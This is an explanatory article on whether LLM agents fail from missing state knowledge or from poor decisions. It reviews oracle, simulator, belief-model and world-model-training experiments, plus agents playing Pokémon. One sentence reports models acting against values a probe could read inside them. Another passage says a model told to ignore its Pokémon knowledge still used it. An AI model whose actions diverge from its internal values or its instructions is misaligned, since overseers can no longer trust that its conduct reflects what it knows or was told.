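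$$\Delta_o = J(\text{agent with information } o) - J(\text{agent alone}).$$

Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks alone and 70% when it is always given the true state. Not knowing the state lowered its success rate by 40 points, and its failures on the remaining 30% of tasks must have another cause. Sinha and colleagues used similar logic in their running-total task, where they supplied both the facts and the plan to isolate execution.

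### Three puzzles and three kinds of help

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, built three puzzles for which a program can always compute the true state and the best next move:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes elements from a list, one at a time, until it matches a shorter target list. It has to work from left to right.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching tree for a node with a certain value. It can open one node at a time to see that node's children.
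- In GridWorld, it walks to a goal on a grid with holes. Stepping into a hole costs extra, and the agent has a limited budget.

The state oracle adds a short, exact description of the current situation to the prompt. The plan oracle adds a small task for the current turn that is one of the best possible moves. History pruning deletes all the earlier steps. The agent would need those steps to work out the state itself, so pruning is always combined with the state oracle. Rakhsha and colleagues tested the six possible combinations on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their separate reasoning mode was off.

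In one ListWorld task, the list starts as [4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 8] and the target is [4, 2, 5, 8], so the agent must remove the 9 and the 7. Positions count from zero. The agent has already removed the 9 at position 1, and the environment replied only that this worked. The list is now [4, 2, 7, 5, 8], with the 7 at position 2, but the prompt still shows the original list, where the 7 is at position 3. If the agent removes position 3, it loses the 5, which it can't put back, and the task is over.

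| Help | Added to or removed from the prompt | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Work out the current list, see that the 7 must go, find its position |
| State | Adds the current list | See that the 7 must go, find its position |
| Plan | Adds a job such as "remove the 7" | Work out where the 7 is now |
| State and pruning | Adds the current list, removes the earlier steps | See that the 7 must go, find its position |

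### The most useful help depended on the puzzle

Most kinds of help raised the success rate in most cases, but no single kind was best everywhere. Pruned history helped most in ListWorld, where the agent might otherwise use an outdated list. The state oracle helped most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent has to go back to branches it left many turns ago. In GridWorld, planning helped, the state oracle made little difference, and pruning made results worse.

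Plan hints helped little in ListWorld. The example suggests that this is because the agent still has to count, which is harder than knowing that the 7 must be removed.

Pruning helped the two smaller Qwen3 models but hurt the two larger ones, and it made GPT-4o slightly worse in ListWorld. The state description contains everything an ideal agent would need, so the larger models must have been getting something else from the history, perhaps examples of their own correct reasoning. A small model's history may contain more errors for it to imitate, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

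Larger models also gained more from the state oracle, but their tasks were longer. To compare models fairly, Rakhsha and colleagues set task lengths so that every model started from a success rate of about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld. Longer tasks have more changes to keep track of, so the extra gain may come from task length rather than model size.

In some settings, the models chose a best move more than 60% of the time but completed almost no tasks. Mistakes are especially damaging in ListWorld because a wrong removal can't be undone.

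### A plan also describes the world

It is tempting to read the gain from the state oracle as the cost of a poor world model, and the gain from the plan oracle as the cost of poor decision-making. The two kinds of help overlap too much for that. To compute the best move,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

the program needs the true state $s$ and the true consequences of every action, because the best achievable action value $Q^*$ depends on both. The hint passes some of this on. "Remove the 7" implies that the 9 has already gone. A hint to walk left around a hole spares the agent from predicting what the hole would cost as well as from comparing the routes.

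The state oracle can also reduce how much planning the agent has to do. In TreeWorld, a good description of the state lists the nodes the agent hasn't opened yet. An agent with that list hardly needs a strategy, since opening any promising node on it is a sensible move.

Even if the two oracles didn't overlap, their combined gain wouldn't equal the sum of their separate gains. Suppose an agent must get the state right and make the right choice to succeed, and it does each half the time, independently. It succeeds 25% of the time alone, 50% with either oracle and 100% with both. Whichever oracle is added first raises success by 25 points, and the second raises it by 50. Rakhsha and colleagues average each oracle's effect over the settings of the others, which is reasonable but doesn't divide the failures into two separate groups.

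For the hints to help, the agent also has to follow them. A model may read a correct hint in its prompt and still do something else, which Rakhsha and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' models acted against values that a probe could read inside them.

### An exact simulator

A cleaner test would tell the agent what each action leads to without revealing which action is best. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) came close by giving nine models that can read images a copy of the task environment. At every step, the agent could either try an action in the copy and see the true result, or act for real. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, finding a place in a 3D home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

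| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

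Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. The reported fractions imply about 680 tasks per model, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 gained more on Frozen Lake, rising from 77% to 89%, and on Sokoban, rising from 6% to 14%.

Some agents rarely used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, used it in 0.3% of the navigation tasks. But most of the very low rates come from a separate test with questions about pictures, which used a video generator instead of the simulator. The generator's images were sometimes misleading, so ignoring it may have been reasonable. Low use can't fully explain the poor results, because Llama-4-Maverick used the exact simulator almost every time and its score fell by eight points.

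Qian and colleagues estimated that agents misused about 15% of predictions, though the figure is rough because GPT-4o helped sort the cases. Agents often looped or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but agents probably call the simulator more often when they are already in trouble.

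When the researchers made simulation compulsory, results got even worse. Part of this may be an artefact of the step limit, because the published algorithm counts trying an action in the copy as a step, just like a real action. An agent that tests every move first would have only half as many real moves.

The results still count against the view that agents mainly lack good predictions, because most of these agents did no better when they could get a perfect prediction on request. But a simulator shows only the results of the actions that the agent tries in it. In Sokoban, the true result of one push doesn't show that the box will be stuck ten moves later. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 had the agent plan inside a simulated game before acting, and scores rose greatly, though that work used much newer models.

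### Supplying what the agent can't see

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave agents a different kind of help. A simulator answers "what if?", but an agent looking for an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen first needs to know where the egg might be. They wrote a program that keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything seen so far:

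$$b_t = P(s_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t).$$

If the egg could be in the fridge, on the counter, in the microwave or in the bin, the program starts by giving each place a 25% probability. When the agent opens the fridge and finds no egg, the fridge's probability drops to zero and the other three rise to 33% each. The agent can query the program for an object's location at any time.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in three text games with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Access to beliefs generally helped, and it usually helped more when paired with a checker that rejected impossible actions. Sonnet already completed nearly everything in ALFWorld and the science game ScienceWorld, so it only got slightly faster there. The improvement was substantial in BabyAI, where the agent sees only part of a grid. The checker made little difference to Sonnet in BabyAI, probably because Sonnet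 rarely tried anything impossible.

In a further test with the two smaller models, the program reported what the agent had already seen, but for anything else answered only that the agent hadn't seen it yet. Full beliefs consistently worked better, so better memory alone doesn't explain the gains.

Knowing the probabilities also helped. In one version of ALFWorld, some hiding places were much more likely than others, with the probability of the $k$-th most likely place proportional to $1/k^{1.25}$. With four places, the probabilities are about 54%, 23%, 14% and 10%. An agent that searches in that order opens 1.8 places on average, compared with 2.5 in random order. Agents given the probabilities found things in fewer steps than agents given only the list of possible places, though both completed about as many tasks.

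However, the program used facts about the game that no agent could have worked out from its observations. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the bin, and the egg was already in the bin. Without the beliefs, Sonnet spent all its actions searching shelves, drawers and cupboards. With them, it soon reached the bin, because the program's list left out the places where the game never puts eggs. The experiment shows that true facts about the world improve an agent's choices, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from tracking the state and how much from inside knowledge of the game.

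Agents used this help better than Qian and colleagues' agents used the simulator. An agent that asks about the egg gets an answer it can act on at once, whereas a simulator helps only if the agent thinks of the right action to try. Questions also didn't count as actions in the game.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

An oracle disappears when the experiment ends. Developers can instead train the model itself to predict its world better and then see whether it also acts better. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method for this, RWML. The model acts in the environment, and the software records every action with its result. The model then practises predicting those results. If $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted description of the next state and $s_{t+1}$ the real one, the reward is

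$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in meaning between the two texts, as measured by another network, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. This reward does not depend on whether the agent completes its task.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B in τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer service requests.

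| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Imitating the exact wording of the results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Training only on prediction made the agents better at acting. The format-only run used the same data and amount of training, so neither familiarity with the environment nor better formatting explains much of the gain. The RWML agents also made fewer invalid tool calls in τ²-bench, where the share fell from 25% to 9%.

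In ALFWorld, training on task success added 68 points and RWML only 20, while in τ²-bench RWML added slightly more than training on task success. Practising the tasks also teaches a model where household objects are usually kept, so the ALFWorld gap doesn't prove that decision-making was the bigger problem there. RWML also doesn't work for every model. In τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn its better predictions into better actions, which is further evidence that knowing more about the world doesn't automatically improve an agent's choices.

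The row for imitation shows that what the model learns to predict matters. Most of what an environment returns is irrelevant to the next decision. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model write down, before each action, its beliefs about the environment and the information it needed. The software searched recorded runs for relevant evidence, a larger model wrote the answers, and the agent trained on those answers.

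After the same reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 74.0% of ALFWorld tasks without world-model training, 76.8% with training to predict the next observation, and 83.1% with the new method. In WebShop, the figures were 59.4%, 67.2% and 73.4%. Some of the new method's advantage may come from the larger model, whose answers could pass on its own knowledge.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a "world model" that labels each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy, and replaces the noisy ones before the scaffold carries them out. It doesn't predict observations. This raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative they tried. But judging whether an action will help is close to estimating its action value, and rewriting the action is what a policy does, so the result supports improving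 decisions at least as much as improving predictions.

### Pokémon with and without a map

Public attempts to have chat models finish the early Pokémon games are an accidental, uncontrolled version of the same experiment. The player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges and beats a series of final opponents, which takes a person about 25 hours. Since 2025, agents have attempted these games with very different amounts of help.

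| Agent and game | Help from the scaffold | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Facts from the game's memory, a navigation tool | Near the third badge after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Position, team and map data from memory, a grid over the picture, a text map | Finished in May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Marked walkable tiles, labels on people and items | Reached the last cave after roughly 200,000 steps, then got stuck |
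| Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Much the same | Reached the last cave after about 30,000 steps, then got stuck for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Much the same, plus zoom, saved screenshots and longer button sequences | Finished in May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots, with no maps or data from memory | Finished |

Gemini finished Pokemon a year before Claude. Its scaffold read the player's position and map details directly from the game's memory, according to the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* adds that the model also received a text-based map. This is close to a state oracle. Claude's scaffold also read some facts from memory, so the two scaffolds differed in degree, and Gemini was also a different model that was better at reading this sort of image.

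According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept overlooking a key card on the floor. In the last cave, the player has to push boulders onto switches, but neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 seemed able to see the switches. Opus 4.7 could see them without the new zoom tool, and the post attributes its success in finishing the game to its better vision.

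A viewer who commented on the post argued that the model often had the information it seemed to lack, but failed to keep it or act on it. The viewer had watched Opus 4.6 identify the odd-looking tile as a possible switch, then dismiss it as decoration. At one point the model had also written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

Later models needed less help. A Gemini model finished Blue again a couple of months before Claude's win, without the text map or the data on walkable tiles, though it could still write its own route-finding programs. Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a full run of a remake of Red from screenshots alone. qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* tested the claim with a scaffold that sent the model only a screenshot and its own notes. Fable 5 won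 the first badge in 1,785 turns, for $65.40.

The model evidently also had help from its training data, which included material about these games, as it does for all the leading models. It was instructed to ignore anything it remembered about Pokémon, yet early on its output named the creature its rival was about to choose. A remembered walkthrough works like an oracle for both the state and the plan, and nobody can switch it off for comparison.

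In a later run, the agent was given a list of choices instead of the map. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the game this way in under a week in September, and that Claude Opus 5 helped when it got stuck. A list of sensible choices already contains much of the plan, so the run doesn't show that choosing was the easy part.

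An earlier failure in qingze's scaffold shows how little the true state can help. A small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions fail. It received a fresh screenshot on every turn but kept relying on the note for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. The instructions now tell the model to treat its notes as past guesses.
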